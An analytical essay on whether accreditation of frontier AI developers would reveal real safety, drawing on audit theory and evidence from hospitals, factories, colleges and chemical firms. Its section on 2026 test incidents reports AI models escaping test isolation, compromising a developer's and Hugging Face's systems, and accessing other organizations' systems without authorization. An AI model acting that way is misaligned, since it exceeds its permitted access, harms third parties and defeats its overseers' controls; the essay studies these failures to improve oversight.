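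Part of this argument comes from accounting. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argued that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver, and that audits often damage the audited organizations by imposing values of their own. An article in *The Independent* on the same trend said that even radical critics of government had started to phrase their demands as calls for audits, with little debate about whether audits improve anything.

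LSE's *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a summary of Power's research by the university where he teaches, explains that an organization has to make an activity auditable before anyone can audit it, usually by measuring it. People then direct their effort towards the measurements. Value-for-money audits, for instance, aimed to show whether policies worked but tended to turn attention towards measurable outputs and costs. In risk management, organizations similarly concentrated on risks that were easy to audit and neglected complicated ones, as well as those that arise from the connections between organizations.

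An AI developer could go wrong in the same way. It can count the employees who finished a security course and the tests that have a signed checklist, but it can't easily measure how well its isolation would withstand next year's model. Separate audits of two companies could also miss the risk of a model escaping from one company's test into the other's network, because that risk arises between organizations.

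*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offered a broader sociological theory two decades before Power's book. It argued that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them. These structures bring a company legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. When the structures interfere with the work, the organization keeps the two separate, which the theory calls decoupling. The abstract describes "a logic of confidence and good faith" that replaces inspection. One of the article's propositions, as reproduced in AcaWiki's *Institutionalized organizations*, is that such organizations try to minimize inspection by both their own managers and outsiders.

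This can happen without anyone lying. A safety committee can meet every month and take its job seriously while the engineers who set up the tests rely on habits the committee has never heard of.

Whether the theory applies to AI developers depends on what kind of organization they are. Meyer and Rowan contrasted organizations that depend on legitimacy to survive with those shaped mainly by the demands of technical production. Developers seem to be the technical kind when they build capabilities, since customers soon notice if a model can't write working code. But a weak safety control may cause no harm for years, so developers get little warning from the work itself when practice no longer matches procedure. Under the theory, one would expect decoupling in a developer's safety processes even if the rest of the company is well managed.

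This is fairly thin evidence, though. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, accepted that many claims in his book needed more empirical support, and that researchers had yet to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, was still answering critics, with a model of how audit trails shape organizations. Power, and Meyer and Rowan, give good reasons to suspect that passing an audit means little, but doubts about audits in general don't establish how much any particular scheme reveals. Studies that compare certified organizations with others test that suspicion more directly.

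### What written claims make possible

Defenders of modest criteria can reply that a written claim, even a self-serving one, gives outsiders something to check. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Without that written commitment, Stelling and colleagues could not have pointed to a broken promise.

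Written claims can also create liability. Under SB 53, for example, developers can be fined for not following their own frameworks. Publishing the claims also exposes omissions, because it lets outsiders compare companies. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' documents and found that nine scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

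Finally, an accreditor can raise a low standard over time. When one company makes a commitment, its competitors find it harder to claim that the commitment is impractical, and the accreditor can add it to the criteria at the next revision. The median company scored 18%, while the best existing provisions combined would score 54%, which suggests the standard could rise considerably. The gap is widest in governance, where the corresponding scores are 20% and 75%. Companies could close much of that gap by copying what banks and nuclear operators have long done, such as setting up risk committees and internal audit.

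Power's own influence gives the reply some support. After the banking crisis, a House of Commons committee named him when it recommended that auditors use a graduated scale of concerns in their reports, according to LSE. The committee's solution to uninformative audits was to make the reports more informative.

The reply is right about what documents make possible, but each benefit depends on someone comparing the promise with the conduct, bringing the case, publishing the comparison or raising the standard. Liability under SB 53 can also discourage clear commitments, because a company's lawyers will prefer "may" to "will". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments expose a company to liability, and regard that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with what a frontier developer might lose by delaying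 a major model. Documentation is a useful start, but it is not worth much unless someone with access to the company's records follows it up.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

The disagreement is partly about numbers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a process is adequate, given that it passed, is

P(adequate | pass) = P(pass | adequate) × P(adequate) ÷ P(pass).

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's safety process is adequate, and suppose 95% of adequate processes pass. If 85% of inadequate processes also pass, a pass raises the outsider's confidence to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. If only 20% of inadequate processes pass, the outsider's confidence rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates for AI developers. The table repeats the calculation for other starting levels of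 confidence.

| Confidence before the assessment | After a pass, if 85% of inadequate processes pass | After a pass, if 20% of inadequate processes pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 80% | 82% | 95% |

Even if the lax assessment passed every adequate process, a pass would raise confidence only from 50% to 54%. An assessment's value as evidence comes almost entirely from failing inadequate processes. It would take about fourteen lax passes in a row to match one pass in the stricter scheme, and only if the assessments were independent. In practice, the same well-written policy would probably pass every time.

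Failing the lax scheme, however, lowers the probability that a developer's processes are adequate from 50% to 25%, since inadequate processes fail three times as often as adequate ones. Minimal criteria can therefore identify some of the worst applicants, even though they provide little information about the rest.

A high overall pass rate also limits how much a pass can raise confidence in an applicant. If 99% of applicants pass, a pass can raise confidence from 50% to at most 50.5%, however good the assessors are. Germany's Accreditation Council refuses so few applications that its decisions can do little to distinguish good programmes from bad ones. They may still protect students, because universities correct faults to pass. An AI scheme could help in the same way, but only if its criteria required developers to fix faults in their isolation as well as in the document describing it.

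### The 2026 test incidents

Several incidents in 2026 raised doubts about whether isolation works. In July, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

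A documentation criterion would almost certainly have missed the fault, because OpenAI had designed controls for this purpose and could presumably have described them. A compliance criterion might have missed it too, because a model can get out of an environment even when staff have set it up as the procedure requires. An adequacy review would have had a better chance of catching the fault, provided the reviewers correctly judged what the models could do, which is much easier in hindsight.

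An effectiveness criterion would have been the most likely to reveal the problem, because evidence of it existed before the breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. An assessor who had examined records of how the isolation was performing in June could have found these signs, though an assessor who came in April or looked only at records the company selected probably would not have.

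CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In other words, the models tried to do things they shouldn't have, and the barriers didn't stop them. A criterion about isolation covers only the barriers, so an accreditor would need a separate one for how a developer detects and responds to a model that keeps trying to get past them.

The review that followed shows how the choice of evidence can limit even a capable outsider. OpenAI (2026) announced that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they produced a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, but the public depends mainly on OpenAI's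 own report for the warning signs that came earlier.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In July 2026, Anadolu Agency attributed the breaches at the first three affected organizations to misconfigured tests. A compliance check on a large enough sample of real tests could have caught any departure from a sound procedure. But if the procedure had no step for checking the configuration, staff could have followed it perfectly, and only an adequacy review or a trial of the isolation would have revealed the gap.

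Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, and a model under test at Google reached outside systems too. An outside testing firm was involved in some of these companies' cases. When a contractor runs part of a test, the developer's own records may be complete and still not contain the fault. Criteria for isolation therefore have to cover the contractor's systems and specify who checks the connection between the two companies before a test begins.

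The White House Accord, which came after these disclosures, includes what amounts to an effectiveness criterion. Mascellino reports that its signatories agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether their controls are working, including those that stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways. An auditor who read only procedures and committee minutes would not meet that criterion. But the accord creates no regulatory requirement, so a developer could break its commitment by hiring such an auditor and still not violate any regulation.

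## Whether accredited organizations perform better

If passing an assessment is a good sign of performance, accredited organizations should do better than others at whatever the assessment covers. Researchers have tested this many times in hospitals and factories by comparing patient deaths, violations of pollution rules and how fast emissions fall. The results are mixed. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because an accredited organization can outperform others for at least three reasons.

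### Three explanations of a difference

Better organizations may be more likely to apply for accreditation. Researchers call this selection. A hospital with tidy records and enough staff has little to fear from an assessment, while a badly run one may put it off.

Preparing for the assessment may also improve the organization. A hospital might write down how its nurses should hand over patients at the end of a shift, discover that few of them do it that way, and retrain them.

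Finally, assessors may screen out the worst applicants. The organizations that pass are then better on average, although none of them has changed.

A legislature deciding whether to make accreditation compulsory needs to know why accredited hospitals may perform better, even though a patient choosing between two hospitals does not. If the reason is that good hospitals volunteer, compulsion would bring in all the others, and the certificate would no longer tell them apart. If preparing for accreditation improves hospitals, compulsion could still produce that improvement, as long as reluctant hospitals prepared as seriously as the volunteers had. If accreditation works by screening out bad hospitals, compulsion would protect patients only if a hospital that failed had to fix its faults or close.

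Research designs differ in how well they separate these explanations.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare accredited and other organizations at one time | Very little | All three explanations |
| Compare organizations that look alike (matching) | Differences that researchers can measure, such as size | Hidden differences, such as better managers |
| Compare the same organizations before and after accreditation | Lasting differences between organizations | Progress that would have happened anyway |
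| Compare before and after, alongside a group without accreditation | Lasting differences and progress across the whole industry | Organizations that apply when they are already improving |
| Choose at random who gets assessed | Selection | Whether preparation or the certificate's rewards made the difference |
| Recheck accredited organizations independently | The claim that assessors catch every serious fault, if the recheck finds one they missed | Whether the assessment improved anyone |

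Random assignment is rare, although researchers used it in the Indian state of Gujarat to study the terms on which auditors of industrial plants worked. If most of the benefit comes from preparing for accreditation, before-and-after studies that use the year before the certificate as the baseline will underestimate it, because much of the improvement will already have happened.

### Patient outcomes in accredited hospitals

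*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, found 24 studies of accreditation and patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five reported no positive effect, and none concluded that accreditation was harmful overall. This is encouraging, but the count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and studies that find an effect are usually easier to publish. The review's lead author worked for a Saudi accreditation body. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only two schemes, the American Joint Commission's and a Danish national programme.

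In some of these mortality studies, fewer patients died in hospitals that complied closely with the accreditor's standards than in hospitals that complied less. This is decent evidence that the standards reflect real differences between hospitals, which they must do for accreditation to work as screening. But a well-run hospital would probably have both better compliance and fewer deaths even if no assessor had ever visited.

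The South Korean study *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart-attack patients in accredited hospitals were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days, even though they had more coexisting illnesses and more often arrived through the emergency room. Their readmission rates and lengths of stay were no better than those of patients in nonaccredited hospitals. Since the study compared different hospitals, selection could explain the lower mortality.

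*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* followed the same hospitals over time, so lasting differences between hospitals can't explain its results. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke fell after accreditation, with no significant change in the number of medical staff or the mix of patients. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as better drugs or faster ambulances.

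*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group to track trends before and after accreditation, and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. One measure did improve, since fewer patients had a bloodstream infection as a secondary condition. The average stay grew slightly, by 0.10 days, and more patients may have died in hospital. The researchers wondered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks also rose, and they thought that comparing patients with the same serious diagnosis already accounted for much of the difference in severity. Some heart attacks are still much worse than others, so sicker patients may explain the increase.

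Mexico's scheme may be weaker than South Korea's. Still, when a study with a comparison group finds less benefit than studies without one, it is reasonable to suspect that selection or general progress explains some of the benefit reported in the others.

Broader reviews don't settle whether accreditation improves performance. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) reported that the push for accreditation was continuing despite sparse evidence that it worked. *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in healthcare* (Alhawajreh, Paterson and Jackson, 2023) still found inconsistent results. *Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023) covered 33 earlier reviews and described the evidence of an effect as contested.

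The choice of accreditor also seems to make little difference in the United States. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a competitor, DNV. Joint Commission hospitals had lower mortality from heart failure, but most other measures showed no significant difference. Comparing the two accreditors can't show whether either improves outcomes, because it doesn't show how hospitals would perform without accreditation.

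### Rechecking accredited hospitals

Validation surveys test directly whether accreditors catch serious faults. Medicare relies on hospital accreditors, so the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has state inspectors survey a sample of accredited facilities again. CMS uses their findings in a yearly report to Congress.

The main statistic is the disparity rate. According to The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates*, it is

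disparity rate = surveys in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency ÷ all validation surveys.

The disparity rate's denominator includes facilities that had no serious deficiencies, so the rate can be low even when an accreditor misses most of the facilities that had them. Suppose state inspectors recheck 100 hospitals and find serious deficiencies in 20, and the accreditor had missed them in 15 of those 20. The disparity rate is 15%, but the accreditor missed the deficiencies in 75% of the hospitals that had them. An accreditor's disparity rate could also fall without any improvement in its inspections, because its hospitals had fewer deficiencies to miss.

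In its report on fiscal year 2019, quoted in PSQH's *2020 Report to Congress*, CMS found that state inspectors cited serious deficiencies most often in hospitals' physical environment, and that accreditors missed a significant number of these. This is worrying because a fault in a building should be easier to see than a fault in how doctors make decisions.

A second survey is an imperfect check because the hospital may have changed between visits and the state inspectors can make mistakes too. CMS also tried having observers accompany the accreditor's team and score its work, and carried out 30 of these observations in fiscal year 2019. This removes the gap between visits, but an accreditor that knows the regulator is watching will probably send good surveyors and tell them to take their time.

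Concern about missed deficiencies is old. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), by the congressional watchdog GAO, used state inspectors' findings to examine how well the Joint Commission detected hospitals that didn't comply with Medicare's requirements. CMS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to redefine the disparity rate, measure accreditors' performance by it, and require those with unacceptable scores to produce a public plan of correction. In June 2026, CMS (2026) announced a final rule on the oversight of accreditors. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that the rule covers nine organizations that together accredit more than 9,000 providers. One of CMS's reasons for the rule was that some providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare or Medicaid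 terminated them.

### Certified management systems

The best-known certificates for companies are ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001, they cover a company's management system, not the quality of its products or how much it pollutes.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

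Matching can't account for differences the researchers couldn't see, so the adopters may have had better managers from the start. The certificate itself may also have kept companies in business, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. That would benefit the company, but it would be little evidence that the company works more safely. The injury figures are more relevant to safety, and they improved only slightly.

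ISO 14001 allows a more direct test, because regulators record whether factories obey environmental law. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air rules, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance.

The raw difference was tiny, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%. These figures are a little uncertain because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, which can't be right if the uncertified facilities, 96% of the sample, averaged 12.5%.

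Potoski and Prakash suspected that the raw comparison was misleading because certified facilities were not typical. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek certification, perhaps because they had the most to gain. So the researchers modelled which facilities would seek it and used that model to adjust the comparison. After this adjustment, certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7% of the year, or 25 days.

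This implies that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance nearly 19% of the time without their certificates, much more often than facilities that never got one. Certified facilities also did better in simpler statistical models, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. To estimate the effect, the researchers assumed that a facility's emissions affected its compliance only by influencing whether it got certified. They argued that clean-air rules mostly regulate equipment and reporting, not the amount a facility emits. That is plausible, but a facility that emits more may also have more equipment that can break down.

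There are other reasons for caution. Some facilities may still have been preparing for certification during the months the study counted. Regulators also tended to see ISO 14001 as a sign of commitment, so they might have given certified facilities longer to fix problems before listing them as out of compliance. Still, the facilities had to undergo outside audits that could reveal violations, and both managers and regulators told the researchers that these audits discouraged shirking.

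Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, asked whether certified facilities put the standard into practice. Overall, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly in environmental performance. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones. Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains that the poor implementers had spent little time or money maintaining and updating their systems.

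This result gives some support to Meyer and Rowan's theory that organizations separate their formal structures from their work. It doesn't prove that thorough implementation reduces pollution, since well-managed factories may both implement the standard thoroughly and pollute less. But an outsider could have learned little about how clean a factory was from its certificate alone. It would have been more useful to know how seriously the factory took the standard, which a good assessor could find out but a certificate doesn't show.

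### Responsible Care, with and without outside checks

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. American chemical companies responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes covering pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. Their trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

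The early programme had no compulsory outside checks. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the trade association a report signed by its chief executive. The codes specified activities but not results, so a company could satisfy a requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. The association could expel members for persistent failure but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected for its size and line of business.

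Dirtier companies were more likely to join, the opposite of the usual worry that good organizations are the ones that sign up. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a respectable label, especially if nobody will check whether it deserves one. After joining, members didn't improve faster than other companies. Lenox later gave a harsher account, saying that members had cleaned up more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

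The study relied on companies' self-reported emissions, so members that measured more carefully could have looked worse than they were. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that affected a company's decision to join but, they argued, did not affect pollution at the plant in question, and found that membership made pollution worse.

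Members were also often reluctant to share information. In 1992 a campaign group called 192 participating facilities with nine questions about policies they had promised to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, after the industry had introduced reviews by peers from other companies, only a quarter of facilities could or would provide the information.

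From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent third party every three years. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare the same programme with and without outside checks. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, summarize evidence that members' pollution fell more than other companies' after the change. Their own study compared the change in accidents among members with the change among similar non-members, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. They found no significant effect, including on fatal accidents.

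Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents even in the years without compulsory certification. Li and colleagues suggest that certification added little because companies already had their own reasons to prevent accidents. Accidents are also rare, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

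The evidence on pollution fits the view that outside checks can make a weak programme work, but the association had adopted a new management system two years before certification began, and either change could have helped. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King now argues that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and also face a threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners. If so, certification works partly because regulators or campaigners are ready to punish companies that fail.

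### Accreditation and student outcomes

The same comparison is harder to make for universities. Nearly every conventional American college seeks accreditation so that its students can receive federal aid, and those without it are unusual in other ways. Colleges also admit students with very different preparation, and one that admits only excellent students will have a high graduation rate even if its teaching is mediocre.

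Accreditation could also raise a college's graduation rate without improving its teaching. US colleges must be accredited for their students to receive federal aid, and that aid may allow some students to finish degrees they would otherwise have abandoned for lack of money.

The collapse of two large for-profit college chains accredited by ACICS shows that accredited colleges can have very poor student outcomes, but two notorious cases can't establish a failure rate. A more promising approach is to compare accredited colleges with each other, as the US Government Accountability Office did when it compared accreditors' sanctions with student outcomes. If accreditors screened well, the colleges they sanctioned should have had the worst outcomes. In Germany, where refusals are rare, such a study would have to use the conditions attached to accreditation instead.

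### Why the same studies would fail for AI developers

The factory studies compared thousands of sites, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and no statistical method can make up for so small a sample.

Suppose there were ten AI developers, five of them accredited, and accreditation halved each company's yearly chance of a serious incident from 40% to 20%. After a year, a standard significance test would detect even this large a difference only about 3% of the time, because a significant result would require a split such as four companies with incidents in one group and none in the other. More years of data would help, but by then the models, the companies and the accreditation criteria would all have changed.

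Catastrophes are even harder to count. If a study compared five accredited developers with five unaccredited ones over ten years, and each unaccredited developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which accreditation halved, there would be a 47% chance that none of the ten caused one. The study then couldn't show whether accreditation worked. King and Lenox considered chemical accidents too rare to reveal much about a company's performance, so they measured toxic emissions instead.

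Frontier AI has no agreed outcome measure comparable to toxic emissions. One could count the times a model escapes from a test environment, but a developer that monitors closely will find more escapes than one that hardly looks. If accreditation improved monitoring, it could make a developer's record look worse even as its safety improved. Counts of disclosed incidents are especially unreliable because the developer also decides what to disclose.

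Hospital researchers sometimes use process measures, which track how often staff give treatments known to help, instead of counting deaths. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) used 16 quality measures to compare hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with others. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Commission. Process measures are useful in medicine because years of trials have connected particular treatments with survival. AI developers have much less evidence that, say, an extra month of testing prevents a disaster.

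An outsider could still measure how well particular controls work. The same specialists could try to break out of every developer's test environments, with the same tools and the same amount of time. This would produce many observations a year and wouldn't reward a developer for failing to notice its own incidents. However, it would measure only one kind of safety, and the Responsible Care studies suggest that good results on one kind don't guarantee good results on another. Members had more pollution but fewer accidents in the early years, and certification later seems to have reduced pollution without reducing accidents. An AI scheme might likewise greatly reduce employees' mishandling of customers' data without making a model any less likely to escape.

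### Which findings carry over

The evidence that accreditors miss serious faults applies best to AI developers, because it depends on how inspections work, not on how many organizations there are or how often disasters happen. Validation surveys would also be easier to use on AI developers than most other study designs, because a government could recheck every accredited company instead of a small sample. Even one serious fault that an assessor missed would be worth knowing about, whether or not the number of missed faults was statistically significant.

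The ISO 14001 evidence on poor implementation probably also applies to AI developers. A developer, like a factory, can have a certificate and neglect the routines it covers. An accreditor should therefore report how thoroughly a developer carries out each control, since differences in thoroughness mattered most among factories and a pass alone would hide them.

Responsible Care's early years are a weaker guide. A careless AI developer would have the same reason as a careless chemical company to join a respectable scheme that nobody checked, but it would find it harder to hide among five or ten companies that journalists and governments watch closely than a chemical company did among 1,500. Economists also expect small groups to cooperate more readily, because one large member may gain enough from the group's reputation to contribute more than its share.

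The better compliance that Potoski and Prakash found among certified factories may not extend to AI developers at all. Those factories already faced detailed laws, government inspections and fines, and the researchers expressly did not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if these were weaker. AI developers face far less regulation of this kind. A management-system certificate might help a developer obey a safety law that it would otherwise break through ignorance or disorganization, but it can't help much where no such law exists.

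None of the estimated effects, including the 25 days a year from American factories and the mortality figures from South Korean hospitals, can be used to calculate how much less likely an accredited developer would be to lose control of a model.

Studying individual controls instead of whole companies could recover some of the lost statistical power. A developer may run hundreds of test environments. An accreditor could choose half of them at random for a thorough outside check, and specialists could later try to break out of environments in both halves without knowing which had been checked. If they escaped from the checked half less often, by more than chance would explain, that would be evidence that the checks improved isolation, because random choice rules out selection bias. The result might understate the benefit, since an engineer who learns of a fault in one environment will probably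 fix it in the others.

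## Conditional accreditation

An accreditor that finds a serious but fixable fault can usually choose among several outcomes between a clean pass and refusal.

### Between pass and refusal

A condition comes with a pass, which the organization keeps only if it fixes a named defect in time. A recommendation is only advice. Ignoring it has no direct consequence, although the next assessors may ask about it. (Assessors also "recommend" an outcome to the deciding body, which is a different use of the word.)

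Probation applies to the whole organization. It remains accredited, but the accreditor declares that it falls short and could lose its accreditation. With a shortened term, the accreditor comes back sooner but doesn't require any particular repair. This makes sense if the assessors have doubts but can't point to a defect.

Accreditors often combine these outcomes. For example, a college on probation usually also has a list of defects and a deadline. An accreditor can also add a limitation, which restricts what the organization may do until it fixes the defect.

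An effective accreditation condition has five parts: a finding, a required remedy, a deadline, the evidence that will show fulfilment, and a consequence for failing to comply. "Improve containment testing" has only a vague remedy, so a developer could run one more test and claim to have complied, and the accreditor would have no good basis for disputing the claim.

### The American ladder

American college accreditors use increasingly severe sanctions. GAO's *Higher Education* (2014) sets out the common definitions that the regional accreditors, which mostly accredited public and nonprofit colleges, had agreed on by then. A warning and probation both mean that a college fails at least one standard, but probation signals a more serious concern. A show-cause order requires the college to demonstrate why it should keep its accreditation. The last step is withdrawal of accreditation, which ends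 the college's access to federal student aid.

The national accreditors, which mostly accredited for-profit colleges, had no such agreement. According to the Center for American Progress (2016), a think tank, some responded to a serious failing with probation, some with show cause and some with both. Some treated a sanction as a short last chance, and others as the start of a long effort to improve. A student who read that a college was on probation couldn't easily tell how much danger it was in.

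Federal rules limit how long a college may take to comply. The limit used to be two years, or less at colleges with only short programmes. The Department of Education replaced it with a Federal Register rule, *Student Assistance General Provisions, The Secretary's Recognition of Accrediting Agencies* (2019), which took effect in July 2020. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the deadline must be reasonable and can't exceed four years or 150% of the length of the college's longest programme, whichever is less.

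| Longest programme | Old limit | Current limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1 year | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 4 years |

A student could therefore enrol at a four-year college on the day its accreditor found a failing and graduate before the college had to fix it. Accreditors may set shorter deadlines or extend the limit for good cause, and they must act immediately if they judge that a case warrants it. If the college has not fixed the failing by the deadline, the accreditor must take adverse action, such as withdrawing accreditation, but it can wait while students finish or transfer.

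The department released a new rule in October 2026, to take effect in July 2027. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the department said it had made no substantive changes to its August draft. That draft, published in the Federal Register, keeps the limits in the table but no longer requires accreditors to monitor noncompliant colleges continuously where warranted. Accreditors will need only a written policy for evaluating those colleges' progress.

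The draft is stricter about noncompliance whose cause is beyond a college's control, such as a natural disaster. Accreditors can already tolerate this for up to three years. Under the draft, they would also have to enforce intermediate checkpoints, and they could grant an extension only for a new and independent cause. Without that limit on extensions, a college could use the same excuse each time a deadline approached.

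### How often accreditors used it

GAO counted at least 984 sanctions between October 2009 and March 2014 against 621 colleges, about 8% of those the accreditors covered. About 4% went on probation, and 66 colleges, less than 1%, lost their accreditation. At that rate, an accredited college had roughly a one in 470 chance of losing its accreditation in any year.

Of the 66 colleges, 45 had received at least one earlier sanction during the period, so accreditors usually imposed lesser sanctions before the most severe one. Of the 328 colleges that went on probation, only 23% received a different sanction or a second probation. Most of the others may have fixed their problems, or their accreditors may have let the matter drop. Some had gone on probation too recently for a further sanction to follow. The count doesn't show how many colleges fit each explanation.

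GAO then checked whether accreditors were more likely to sanction colleges with weak student outcomes. It combined several outcomes, including graduation, dropout and loan default rates, into one indicator and compared the best quarter of colleges with the worst. On average, colleges with weak outcomes were no more likely to go on probation or lose accreditation than colleges with strong ones. This was also true for national accreditors alone, but regional accreditors did sanction colleges with weak outcomes more often, although the evidence for private colleges was only moderately strong.

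Both kinds of accreditor were more likely to sanction colleges with weak finances. Accreditors told GAO that academic quality was harder to judge because there were fewer agreed measures of it. The official outcome data also had gaps. Graduation rates, for instance, left out part-time students, who make up a large share of community college students. Some accreditors may also have worked privately with weak colleges instead of sanctioning them. The study suggests that accreditors acted most readily on what they could measure, but it doesn't prove that they ignored bad teaching.

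The figures are old, and GAO's *Higher Education* (2019) repeated the finding on student outcomes without a new count. It also noted that the department still did not use data on sanctions consistently. The basic difficulty probably remains, and an AI accreditor would face it too. The accreditor could easily write a condition about a missing approval form, but would need much more skill and confidence to write one about a test environment that a future model might escape from.

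### Why a smaller sanction can be stronger

Refusing accreditation can harm everyone involved. A college that loses accreditation may close, and its students may have to start again elsewhere. One accreditor told GAO that policymakers thought accreditors withdrew accreditation too rarely, but that the public in the affected region could react angrily when they did.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) made the general argument for smaller sanctions. If a regulator's only sanction is to shut a business down, it will rarely do so, and businesses know this. The book proposed a pyramid that starts with persuasion and warnings and rises through fines to the loss of a licence, with the regulator moving up when a business won't cooperate. The harshest sanctions still matter, because businesses cooperate at the lower levels partly to avoid harsher ones.

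Suppose refusal would cost a developer $1 billion, but an accreditor refuses only 1% of the developers that deserve it. The expected cost of deserving refusal is then $10 million. Suppose also that in 60% of such cases the accreditor imposes a condition that costs $50 million to fulfil. The expected cost of the condition is $30 million, so the smaller sanction gives developers three times as much reason to fix the fault beforehand.

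Critics can reply that conditions let accreditors pass applicants that should fail. An assessor who dreads refusing a powerful applicant can set a condition instead and feel that they have done something. This worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on what the accreditor would have done without conditions.

Suppose 100 applicants share a serious defect. An accreditor that can impose conditions refuses 5 of them, accredits 75 with a condition and passes the other 20 outright. If it would have passed 90 without the option of conditions, then conditions reduce the number of accredited organizations with the defect as long as more than 5 of the 75 fix it. If it would have passed only 30, more than 65 of the 75 have to fix it. Conditions therefore clearly help when an accreditor is reluctant to refuse applicants, but are risky when it is strict. Accreditors that refuse almost nobody,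 like Germany's, seem more reluctant than strict, although a low refusal rate doesn't show how many applicants deserved refusal.

Some systems limit the risk by restricting when assessors may use a condition. Under the 2018 assessment framework of NVAO, which accredits Dutch degree programmes, a decision can be positive, conditionally positive or negative. The shorter of the framework's two assessments has four standards. A programme can get the conditional decision in this assessment only if it fully meets the standard on intended learning outcomes and partly misses no more than two of the others. The panel must also recommend conditions, and the programme has at most two years to meet them. A programme that fails any standard outright gets a negative decision.

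Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can together count as a major one. The certifier can issue a certificate once it has accepted a plan to correct any minor nonconformities, but it must first verify that any major ones have been corrected. If it can't do so within six months of the initial audit, it must repeat the main stage of that audit.

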